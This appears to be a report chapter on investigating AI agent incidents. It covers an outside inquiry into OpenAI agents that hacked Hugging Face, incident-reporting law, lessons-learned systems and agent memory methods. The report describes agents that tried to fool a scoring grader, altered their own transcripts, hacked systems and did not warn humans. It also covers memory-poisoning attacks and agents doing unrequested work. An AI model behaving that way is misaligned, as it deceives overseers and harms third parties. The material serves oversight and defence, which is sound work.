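Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their methods and findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices, but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them, though it covered the cost of the AI they used for analysis.

The agreement set seven questions:

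1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to hide their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did ExploitGym contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. It also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether that behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI had responded. So the outside investigators did not examine the 27 June decision either, and neither report explains it.

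At first OpenAI chose the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. OpenAI then added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, but the full set arrived too late in the first visit to study properly. Most of the entries were fragments of files, and the board held about 63,000 separate messages. On the second visit, the investigators traced messages back to the agents that had written them and found that most of the activity was missing from the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

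The investigators then tested whether this larger set was complete. An AI analyst searched the transcripts for the author of each of 100 randomly chosen messages. It found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, and that gaps within the transcripts reduced their coverage to a little over 90%. A sample of 100 is also consistent with a figure just under 95%, so "well over" is slightly generous. Anyone reviewing records that someone else selected should run a similar check.

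Working from the fuller records, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Agents had already worked out the answers by improper means, but their reasoning traces show that they expected a grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so they could have passed by submitting the answers. If this account is right, guarding the solutions more closely would not have prevented the attack, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

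The investigators also searched for agents that had thought of warning a human. They found three to six, none of which warned a human.

### Gaps in the evidence

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them. Most transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity, and agents had altered small parts of about 7% of them. The investigators discovered the alterations only on their third visit. If OpenAI had limited them to the original two days, they would have treated those records as sound in their report.

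The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was sensible containment, but it prevented replays in which an agent was restarted without the message board, or with a task it could solve, to see whether it still attacked. That was a serious loss, because replays had changed Anthropic's view of its own incidents. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping one copy of the model in a sealed environment for investigators.

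Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that these agents used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI credits and that the researchers warned that relying on them could weaken the investigation. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them but doubt they would have noticed if it had.

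The investigators checked what they could by hand, and they are probably right that people alone could not have done the work in the time available. A model from another developer, run on OpenAI's own machines to keep the data in-house, could have repeated part of the analysis. This would have exposed some errors specific to Sol, though it would not have caught every error.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. One noted removal concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not check its claims. Because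 OpenAI drew on their work and both teams used OpenAI's records, agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be.

### How independent was it?

On 28 July, a day before the terms were settled, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. Under the proposal, AI companies would log every case in which an agent clearly acted against its users' or developers' intentions, and would investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. The investigations would establish what the agent did and why, whether it would have done worse in other circumstances, how training produced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would work.

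METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was the narrower kind, and its investigators had much less access than METR had asked for.

| Access METR proposed | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Could use GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model |
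| Complete transcripts, or the environments themselves | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, for the most thorough inquiries | None |

Critics object that an inquiry on these terms is not independent. OpenAI decided which dates and records the investigators saw, agreed to the questions, and could cut text from the report. It can also decline to invite the same people next time, which gives them a reason to avoid offending it. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the details of the incident scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

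Wijk and colleagues reply that it is very valuable to bring in outsiders early, while the company is still working out what happened. Their visits support this, because each time their drafts said that the records were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more, and the findings improved. If they had waited for ideal terms, staff might have forgotten details or records might have expired. Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to publish so much, so the realistic alternative was probably OpenAI's account alone.

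The reply justifies accepting the invitation, but it doesn't make the inquiry fully independent. The investigators reached their own conclusions and were frank about their limits, so their account of what the agents did from 7 to 13 July deserves a good deal of trust, but it offers no reassurance about the questions OpenAI kept out of scope. Some outside access has followed. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents.

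Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies before anything goes wrong, with the same access as employees. Outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such testing could not have caught this incident because the main model involved was never meant for release. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it is working towards becoming such an evaluator, but its point about timing is sound. An embedded evaluator might have heard about the message board in May. But OpenAI's own staff heard about it then too, so an evaluator would also need to report to someone who could stop a test.

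### The comparison with air crashes

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious to learn that an aircraft manufacturer had limited a crash investigation in this way. Fortune (2026) took up the comparison and concluded that the United States needs an AI regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence.

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work. It is a federal agency separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes and enforces the safety rules. The law makes the NTSB responsible for investigating civil aviation accidents, so it doesn't need to be invited. It can inspect wreckage, take the flight recorders, and demand documents and testimony.

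The NTSB still depends on the companies involved. It usually makes the manufacturer and the airline "parties" to an investigation because they know the aircraft best. Their engineers help gather facts, but lawyers and insurers may not represent the companies. The parties can propose findings, but the NTSB does its own analysis and decides the probable cause.

OpenAI's researchers had a similar role when they explained the data to Wijk and colleagues, so relying on the company's expertise was not the inquiry's main weakness. An NTSB investigator, however, would have chosen the questions, looked at events as far back as May, asked the on-call staff about 27 June, and published without letting OpenAI cut the analysis.

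The comparison has limits, since the NTSB draws on decades of experience with crashes and nobody has comparable experience with agents. NTSB investigations also often take a year or more, while both reports on this incident came out 44 days after the attack ended. Models change so quickly that a finding a year later might concern a system nobody uses, so an AI investigator would need to publish in stages, with the basic facts first, much as METR suggests. It could work without the power to order changes, as the NTSB does. The NTSB's safety recommendations are not binding, and its influence rests largely on the quality of its investigations.

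### What companies must report

In *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, Whitford (2026) writes that existing US rules are poorly suited to incidents in testing and training that are serious but don't pose an imminent risk of catastrophe.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. They must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the attack on Hugging Face caused none of these. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.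 OpenAI's agents mostly tried to deceive an automated grader, and whether the law covers that is open to argument.

New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code that accompanies the Act sets a five-day deadline for the first report when a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. A company could try to use that exemption for an unreleased research model, but the argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol.

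Reporting an incident also requires much less than reviewing it. California asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and a short, plain description, so a company could comply without finding out why its staff let a test continue. The state also exempts the reports from public records requests.

### Liability and candour

Allspaw's argument about engineers also applies to companies. A firm that expects a lawsuit or prosecution has a reason to leave things out of its account. Nobody seems to have studied how much liability reduces candour about AI incidents, but the incentive is clear enough in this case.

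*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) observes that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. Computer-crime law usually depends on intent, so it is unclear how it applies to a company whose agents broke in without instructions. A negligence claim is easier to imagine, and would depend on what the company knew and when. The sentence about 27 June in OpenAI's post-mortem would be the most useful to such a claim. OpenAI deserves credit for keeping that sentence, which a cautious lawyer would have wanted to delete.

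Outside lawyers helped run OpenAI's response, and OpenAI hired experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist them. Companies often do this after a breach, partly because it can keep the experts' work confidential if someone sues. It can also keep the most useful analysis from other companies that could learn from it. OpenAI says little about its staff's decisions. It does not cite liability as a reason, and there may be other reasons, such as the separate review.

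Publishing also attracted attention from politicians. In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and planned a Senate investigation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (midian182) reports that "new, disturbing evidence" prompted the investigation, which followed OpenAI's own. Saying nothing more after the announcement would probably have made the senators more suspicious, because OpenAI was under pressure for answers within days, a month before its post-mortem came out. The public record was also useful to the senators. At a hearing on 30 September, METR's president told them that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

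Aviation law reduces the conflict between learning from accidents and assigning liability by barring the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. The parties can still use the underlying facts. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to AI investigations. A victim such as Hugging Face could then use the transcripts and alerts to seek compensation, but not the investigator's analysis of why staff let a test continue. The protection should not cover a company that destroys records or lies to the investigator.

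## Keeping lessons and getting them used

A finding can help prevent a problem only if someone facing a similar situation knows about it and acts on it. OpenAI's responders identified the agents' message board in June, but those leading the response to the July outage did not know about it. Many organisations try to prevent such gaps by collecting lessons in one place. The US Army and NASA both built large collections, and auditors have twice examined how NASA's managers used the agency's collection.

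### How the Army collects lessons

By 1989 the U.S. Army had made the Center for Army Lessons Learned (CALL) its focal point for reports from exercises and combat. *Army Lessons Learned Program* (2022), the current regulation, defines the stages a lesson goes through. A soldier's first-hand note is an "observation". It becomes a "lesson" if reviewers find it accurate, relevant and likely to help in future. A lesson is either a practice worth copying or a problem that needs fixing. It becomes a "lesson learned" only when the Army has adopted the practice or resolved the problem, and has changed how it works. This definition of "lesson learned" is stricter than CALL's older one and close to NATO's.

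The regulation also defines a "trend" as at least three validated observations from more than one source within a reasonable period. This helps readers avoid mistaking one unit's bad day for an Army-wide fault.

CALL actively gathers lessons on topics set by an annual plan. It sends teams to major exercises and interviews leaders before their units come home from a deployment. Units larger than a brigade must submit a written report within 90 days of returning from a major exercise. A 2018 directive exempted brigades and smaller units from taking part, so what a platoon learns in its own AAR may never reach anyone outside it, although headquarters can still order a report on a particular event.

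CALL distributes lessons through handbooks, bulletins, videos, Army courses and a database that the armed services share. Problems that need a wider decision go to the Army Lessons Learned Forum, where working-level officers, then colonels, then generals try to resolve them. The forum probably matters more than the handbooks, because it can lead to changes in equipment, training or doctrine that affect soldiers who never read a CALL publication.

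The Army has also tried to protect the units that report. The U.S. Army's *Army Lessons Learned Program* (1989) barred using units' reports to evaluate or compare them. The 2022 regulation requires published material to protect the identity and performance of individuals and organisations.

Inspectors check a unit's lessons programme at least every five years, using eight questions. These cover things such as whether the unit has appointed a manager, trained its staff and sent in its reports, but not whether any lesson changed what the unit does.

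Soldiers also have a lot to read. The Center for Army Lessons Learned (CALL) lists 17 publications dated January to June 2026, on subjects from small drones to freeze-dried blood products. *Transforming Lessons Learned* (Hillner, 2024) describes Quick-Fire, a CALL tool that uses generative AI to search observations, doctrine and past publications, and answers questions with links to the documents. Quick-Fire should make lessons easier to find, but Hillner gives no figures on whether soldiers use it or change what they do as a result.

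### NASA's neglected database

NASA started its Lessons Learned Information System on paper in 1992 and moved it to a database two years later. In 1999, NASA lost two Mars spacecraft, one of them because navigation software used English units where it needed metric ones. Investigators were concerned that NASA was not applying what it had already learned.

*NASA* (2002), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, surveyed NASA's 192 programme and project managers and received 115 usable answers. It found that 27% had not known that NASA's lessons-learned database existed, and 43% had submitted nothing to it in the previous two years.

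Ten years later, the database was still little used. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) surveyed the managers of 28 science and space-flight projects. Sixteen had used the database, twelve had contributed to it, and only six called it useful. One manager found nothing of use but noted that "we were able to say that we had checked this box".

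Together, the audits show how an organisation can lose a lesson at every stage, from writing it down to retiring it.

Many lessons never get written down. NASA managers told GAO that they had no time and that admitting mistakes might harm their careers. One observed that people are "never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up". NASA's 2002 and 2005 policies required managers to contribute lessons throughout a project, but in 2007 the agency made matters worse by letting them wait until the project closed, when the team had often moved on and memories had faded. Only 10 of the 28 managers in the later audit knew they were supposed to contribute.

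NASA centers that received more money did not reliably contribute more lessons. Over three years, the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 for work on lessons learned and contributed five lessons, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 and contributed 35. Part of Glenn's money paid for work on behalf of the whole agency, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

Each centre was also supposed to have a committee to validate lessons, with an expert's help if necessary, and develop recommendations from them, but half of the ten centres did not use one for this. NASA officials had already admitted to GAO that the quality of the entries was inconsistent, which gives busy managers another reason not to search them.

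Relevant lessons were hard to find. In GAO's survey, 58% of managers said they could not get the right lessons at the right time. One official reported spending about two weeks reviewing the database for a project. Another manager complained about weeding through irrelevant entries to reach a few "jewels".

NASA counted how often managers searched for lessons but didn't track whether they applied the ones they found. Six of the ten centres also failed to cross-reference lessons to their engineering standards. This may have been the most damaging gap, because engineers have to follow the standards even if they never open a lessons database. Bazel's team lost its lesson about alerts at the same stage.

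Finally, nobody retired old lessons. By 2002 the database held more than 900 lessons, and NASA did not review them after entry to check whether they were still true or relevant. Like Bazel's emergency instructions, an outdated entry can mislead people when they most need help.

Some of the neglect was reasonable. One manager submitted nothing because the lessons concerned only one series of satellites, and the team had already applied them to the next satellite. Managers also learned from project reviews and from talking to colleagues, but lessons rarely passed between centres this way. No manager in GAO's survey claimed to be very knowledgeable about lessons from other centres, and about half knew little about them.

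The Inspector General's auditors questioned whether the database was worth the $782,000 that NASA spent on it in 2011, but the agency's chief engineer thought it was. One of the lost spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, had cost $75 million to develop, so preventing a single loss of that size would pay for the database for about 95 years. NASA could not show that the database had ever prevented such a loss, because it did not record which lessons people applied.

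### Agents that write their own lessons

Software can write an entry after every agent run and search the collection before every task, so neither step has to depend on a busy manager. As Huo and colleagues note, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) established the basic method. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the harness stores it for the next attempt without changing the model.

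In one test, an agent using Reflexion completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks when it could retry tasks it had just failed. Organisations more often need lessons that help with a different task weeks later, and those are harder to write.

Fang and colleagues, at IBM, designed their method for this purpose. It turns transcripts into short pieces of advice, called tips, and gives them to agents on later tasks:

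1. A language model reads the transcript and sorts the agent's reasoning into analysis, planning, checking and reflection. It also decides whether the run succeeded, using a test result if one exists and otherwise relying on signs in the agent's own reasoning.
2. The model works backwards from the outcome to the decisions that led to it, separating the immediate cause from earlier ones. It examines successful runs as well as failures, including runs that succeeded inefficiently.
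3. It writes tips that state what to do, in what steps and in which situations. Each tip records the run it came from and may apply to one application or to any. The model can also divide a run into parts, such as logging in or fetching data, and write two to four tips for each part.
4. As tips accumulate, the system removes names and other details from their task descriptions, groups similar ones, merges duplicates and resolves contradictions.
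5. Before a new task, the system selects relevant tips and adds them to the agent's instructions.

For example, an agent might empty an online shopping basket by removing the items one at a time. The run succeeds, but reviewing it can still produce a tip to use the single command that empties the whole basket. A review held only after failures would miss this.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, such as those for email, music and payments. They used GPT-4.1 to do the tasks and write the tips, and tested the agent on tasks that had not contributed any tips. With the tips, it completed 73.2% of individual tasks, up from 69.6%. AppWorld also groups tasks into scenarios, usually of three variants each, and an agent must complete every variant to pass. On this stricter measure, the agent's score rose from 50.0% to 64.3%,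 and on the hardest scenarios from 19.1% to 47.6%.

Fang and colleagues describe the last result as a 149% relative increase. The percentages are consistent with 56 scenarios, 21 of them hard, which would mean the agent passed 36 scenarios instead of 28, and ten hard ones instead of four. The results are encouraging, but they have no margins of error, and agents sometimes pass or fail by luck. The tips seem to have improved consistency more than ability, since the gain on whole scenarios was about four times the gain on individual tasks.

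### A poor lesson and a good one

In this invented transcript excerpt, an agent removes an unused web address, as Bazel's team did in October 2025.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Count visits to the old address in the past 90 days | 0 |
| 12 | Delete the old address | Deleted |
| 13 | Report to the user | "I removed the address. Nothing depended on it." |

About four weeks later, the security certificate fails to renew because it still lists the old address.

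A poor lesson would be "Be more careful when deleting addresses", which gives the next agent nothing to do. "Never delete an address" is clear enough but would prevent a lot of harmless tidying. A good lesson gives a specific check and says where it applies:

> Before deleting a web address, list the certificates that include it, issue replacements without the address, and confirm that the replacements can renew.
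>
> Applies to: addresses on certificates that renew automatically.
>
> Source: steps 11 to 13 of this run, and the first failed renewal.
>
> Review when: the team changes how it manages certificates.

The agent could not have written this lesson at the end of the run, because nothing had gone wrong yet. Without a test result, Fang and colleagues' method would probably have classed the run as a success. It might then have produced advice for later agents to check for visitors and delete the address, which would repeat the mistake. To get the right lesson, someone has to connect the failed renewal with the run four weeks earlier and correct the memory.

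### Other ways to store and retrieve lessons

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also learns from successes and failures, but it stores general strategies. The agent judges its own runs, so the method doesn't need test results. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, it raised success rates by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

Agent Workflow Memory stores only routines from successful runs. According to Fang and colleagues, it improved the score on WebArena by 51.1% in relative terms. That figure is not comparable with ReasoningBank's, because a relative improvement looks large when the starting score is low.

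In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues have the agent keep a "playbook" of advice and add or edit separate entries instead of rewriting the whole playbook. In one case they observed, a model rewriting its notes cut them from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no notes. On agent tasks, the playbook method did 10.6% better on average than the strong alternatives they compared it with.

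None of these methods settles when an agent should consult its memory. If it reads lessons only at the start, it may lack one it needs halfway through. If it searches at every step, it fills its context (the text it can take into account at once) with repeated text. In *Ask Only When Needed*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called ProactAgent to decide when to search.

During training, whenever the agent chose to search its memory, software also continued the run from the same point without the search. The agent got a reward if searching led to a better result, or to a similar result in fewer steps, and a penalty if searching did worse. The run without the search serves the same purpose as the placebo in ReplayRCA.

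Cai and colleagues compared ProactAgent with other methods on simulated science experiments and household tasks. All of them used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Science tasks completed | Household tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No training or stored lessons | 2.0% | 27.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 1.0% | 31.3% |
| Reflexion | 4.0% | 36.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 52.0% | 67.7% |
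| Reinforcement learning with Reflexion | 55.5% | 67.2% |
| ProactAgent | 73.5% | 71.3% |

Stored lessons did little for this model without training. On the science tasks, ProactAgent scored 18 points higher than the agent that combined training with Reflexion, and it needed about a third fewer rounds of interaction. These gains can't be attributed to better timing alone, because ProactAgent also differed in storing facts, past episodes and skills separately. Its advantage on household tasks was much smaller.

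Most organisations that use agents can't train the underlying model, so they can't copy the whole method. They also generally use much stronger models, which may make better use of a written lesson than Qwen2.5-7B did. Given the results in the table, a memory method that worked well with one model may not work as well with another.

### How stored lessons go wrong

A tip based on a wrong diagnosis can harm every later task that retrieves it. The risk is serious because even strong models often identify the wrong step as the cause of a failed run. Fang and colleagues cite research showing that agents follow retrieved experiences closely and that storing experiences indiscriminately spreads errors from one run to the next.

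If a team can replay the original run, it can test a new tip before storing it by comparing replays with and without the tip. Cai and colleagues' system partly checks entries after storage, raising an entry's priority only when an agent has retrieved it and done better. The Army's definition of a trend suggests the simpler safeguard of treating a tip as provisional until three runs support it. The agents in those runs should not have read the tip first, or they may just be repeating it.

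Agents can also apply a sound lesson too widely. Fang and colleagues tested this by varying how similar a new task had to be to an old one before the agent received the old task's tips. They scored similarity by comparing numerical representations of the two task descriptions, with 1 as a perfect match. At a threshold of 0.6, the agent completed 72.9% of the medium-difficulty tasks. At 0.5, which let in tips from less similar tasks, it completed 64.6%, slightly fewer than the 66.7% it completed with no tips. On hard tasks, the agent did slightly better at 0.5 than at 0.6.

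One possible countermeasure is to have a language model choose the tips, because it can consider what the task involves as well as how similar the wording is. In one comparison using the same collection of tips, this raised the share of scenarios completed from 57.1% to 64.3%, but success on individual tasks hardly changed. The method also requires an extra model call for every task, which is worthwhile where mistakes are serious.

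Stale lessons are harder to study because benchmarks rarely change. AppWorld's simulated apps work the same way throughout, so Fang and colleagues' results can't show what happens to old tips when a real app is updated. Their method records when it created each tip, but it resolves contradictions using factors such as priority and whether the source run succeeded, and it generally prefers tips from successful runs. If a login tip worked in March, the login page changed in June, and a run then failed, the method could keep the March tip because it came from a success. Organisations should give each tip an event or date that triggers a review, and recheck a tool's tips whenever the tool changes.

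Too many tips can distract an agent from its task. On one group of easy tasks, the agent's score fell from 100% without tips to 94.4% with them, though this is consistent with one failure in 18 tasks and may be chance. Limiting the number of tips does not reliably help. When Fang and colleagues used the looser threshold but took tips from only the three best-matching tasks, the agent completed 66.7% of all tasks, compared with 70.2% without the limit and 69.6% with no tips. The limit may have removed some useful tips along with the irrelevant ones.

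An attacker can plant a false lesson. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding malicious entries to the memories and knowledge bases of several agents. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, although fewer than 0.1% of the entries were malicious. The agents' ordinary performance fell by no more than about 1%, so their owners would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

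An agent that writes its own lessons gives attackers another way to influence it. A malicious email like the one in EchoLeak could affect one run and leave behind a tip that affects later ones. Harnesses should therefore keep text from outside sources out of the memory until someone has reviewed it. Recording the source of every tip also helps, because the team can then find and remove everything that came from a compromised run. Merged tips are harder to fix, since one tip may combine advice from several runs, and the team would have to rebuild it from the uncompromised runs.

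Huo and colleagues list wrong and contradictory skills among the unsolved problems of agents that learn from their own runs. They also ask who audits the change when an agent alters its own behaviour. A tip can change an agent's behaviour as much as an edit to its standing instructions, but a team that requires approval before an agent edits those instructions may let it add tips freely.

### Who has learned?

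When an agent stores a tip, its next run may go better, but the people who work with the agent may learn nothing. Microsoft Azure's *Review Agent Insights* describes a product designed to inform them too. After a conversation or investigation, an agent that troubleshoots software systems produces a timeline of up to eight milestones, an assessment of what went well and badly, and up to five things it learned. Staff can read these on a dashboard, rate them and add comments.

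In one of Microsoft Azure's examples, the agent finds that a website is refusing visitors because someone has disabled public access. If the agent remembers this, it can diagnose the problem faster next time. But an engineer who hasn't read the memory entry will have to work out the cause again, and so will an agent from another company that can't read the first agent's memory. It's also possible that nobody has decided whether public access should be disabled.

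In Argyris and Schon's terms, the agent is only a carrier of knowledge. The company loses that knowledge if it switches to another product or clears the agent's memory.

Lessons that only the agent keeps can even make it harder for the organisation to learn. Suppose a login service fails on every third attempt, and an agent learns to keep trying until it gets in. Its tasks now succeed, so its results no longer show the failures that would have alerted the engineers, and the service stays unreliable for everyone else.

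Staff can address this by reading what their agents have learned, but the entries could easily go unused, like those in NASA's database. Azure's dashboard shows up to 1,000 entries per agent, and an agent that handled 30 conversations a day would produce that many in about five weeks. Few teams will read them all, but they could start with the tips that agents retrieve most often, because those affect the most work and may point to a recurring fault. For each tip, a named person can decide whether to add it to the team's own documentation or have the team fix the underlying problem. After a fix, the team can delete the tip that worked around the problem, such as the one about retrying the login service.

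## Turning findings from agent runs into changes

A developer noticed that the 7 a.m. briefing from a personal AI assistant left out overnight emails. In *Writing Postmortems for Your AI Agent*, the developer traces the fault to a setting that made the assistant look back only one hour. The post-mortem recommended changing it to twelve hours, but nobody did, so the same fault returned a few days later.

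The developer now tracks recommendations as action items, and the next morning's briefing confirms their status. This is one person's anecdote, but Bazel's team forgot its alerts in a similar way. The new arrangement relies on the assistant to report on its own repairs, so checking the setting directly would be safer.

An organisation that runs many agents needs a procedure for acting on findings that doesn't depend on someone remembering to do it. Hospitals have investigated serious incidents for about three decades, and much of the procedure below comes from the National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015). RCA2 stands for "root cause analysis and action", and the Foundation added "action" because an analysis that leads to none is a waste of time.

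| Step | What the organisation does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | Stops the harm and saves the evidence | Established |
| Select | Scores incidents and near misses by risk within 72 hours | Established in hospitals |
| Select | Adds a random sample of runs, including successes | Proposal |
| Appoint | Picks reviewers who had no part in the run | Established in hospitals |
| Explain | Looks for several contributing causes | Established |
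| Explain | Tests the suspected causes by replay | Proposal |
| Decide | Gives each change one owner, a date and a measure | Established |
| Test | Reruns the failure many times with the change in place | Proposal |
| Close | Confirms that the change works, and checks again months later | Established in hospitals |

"Established" here means that professional guidance recommends the step and some organisations follow it, but there is little evidence that it prevents harm.

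### Which runs to review

Random sampling finds common faults easily and rare ones hardly at all. Anthropic's July search of its security tests found six affected runs among 141,006. If staff had read 1,000 runs chosen at random, they would probably have seen none of the six:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 0.04

They would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding the fault. But a fault that affects 1% of runs has a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 300. Reading ten runs a week adds up to 520 a year, which is enough to catch most faults that affect at least 0.6% of runs, provided the reader recognises them.

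Automatic triggers are much better at finding rare events. Useful triggers for agents include an irreversible action, the use of a credential the task didn't supply, a second attempt after a refusal, and a person undoing the agent's work. But someone has to think of each trigger in advance. Anthropic's search for break-ins, for instance, did not find the false tip to the police. A random sample can show how much the triggers miss. If reviewers find problems in six of 300 sampled runs and the triggers had flagged only one of those six, the triggers need improvement.

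Teams also have to decide how bad a failure must be before they review it. Johnson's *Post-Mortems for Agent Runs* describes an agent that took five hours to do a one-hour job, partly because it rewrote code nobody had asked it to touch. The team found this annoying and moved on. Two weeks later the agent did the same thing elsewhere in the code. Johnson now writes a post-mortem when a failure causes at least an hour of extra work, or when the same type occurs twice in two weeks. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and a team that runs agents all day might need a higher threshold.

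Near misses also qualify under Johnson's rule, for instance when one alert reviewer stops a bad change that nothing else would have caught. The National Patient Safety Foundation makes the same case for hospitals, where near misses are 10 to 300 times as common as the harmful events they resemble. It objects to the usual practice of investigating only when a patient has been hurt. In the method it recommends, one person scores each event by how severe the plausible outcome is and how likely it is to happen, using definitions the hospital set beforehand. If an agent drafts an email containing a customer's medical details and fails to send it only because the mail server is down, the event would still get a high score under this method, even though it did no harm.

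Collecting more reports than people can deal with creates its own problems. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* examined reports at a Finnish university hospital from 2017 to 2021. In 49% of them, the manager's entry proposed no action or was blank. Some of those errors may have needed none, but the hospital learns very little from forms filled in this way. The Foundation suggests grouping frequent, similar events and reviewing them together every three or six months. Johnson does something similar, rereading each quarter's post-mortems in one sitting. Sometimes three of them point to the same gap, and one change can replace three smaller ones.

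Successful runs are the lowest priority for review, and there seems to be no study of what reviewing them adds for agents. However, the Israeli soldiers who reviewed their successes improved somewhat more than those who didn't. Another reason to include some successes is that an agent that deleted Bazel's unused address would have reported success, so no trigger based on failure would have selected that run. A random sample will contain successes anyway, so the reviewers only have to read them as carefully as the failures.

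### Who reviews, and who decides

In the Army, the people who did the work review it, while hospitals following the National Patient Safety Foundation use a team of four to six people who took no part in the event and who interview those who did. The Foundation reasons that people who feel guilty may demand excessive remedies or steer the discussion away from their own role, and that colleagues find it hard to ask them difficult questions. The team should include at least one person who knows the work well and another who knows nothing about it.

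After a serious incident, the people who wrote the agent's instructions, set its permissions or approved its actions should be witnesses, because they have the most to gain from a finding that the model was at fault. For smaller failures, which don't justify a team of five, Johnson writes a single page within a week, covering what happened, what information the agent had, which safeguards missed the problem, what will change, and which changes the team considered and rejected. Few templates include rejected changes, but recording them is useful because teams tend to add too many rules after a bad week, and a later reviewer can see why the team left some out.

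The Foundation wants the chief executive or another senior manager to approve or reject each proposed change, and to record the reason for any rejection. Senior approval matters for agents because the most effective changes often make them less useful. An engineer can propose banning agents from deleting anything, but someone with wider authority has to weigh the added safety against the extra work for staff.

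Each approved change then goes to one named person who has the power to carry it out. The Foundation warns against giving it to a committee, since shared responsibility makes it less likely that anyone will act.

Teams of AI agents have a similar problem. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose. Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams of nine, with a manager that divided the job among eight programmers, all running on the same model.

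With Claude Mythos Preview, programs built by teams had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs built by agents working alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and when they saw that it was missing patients, they were less likely to fix it. These two differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

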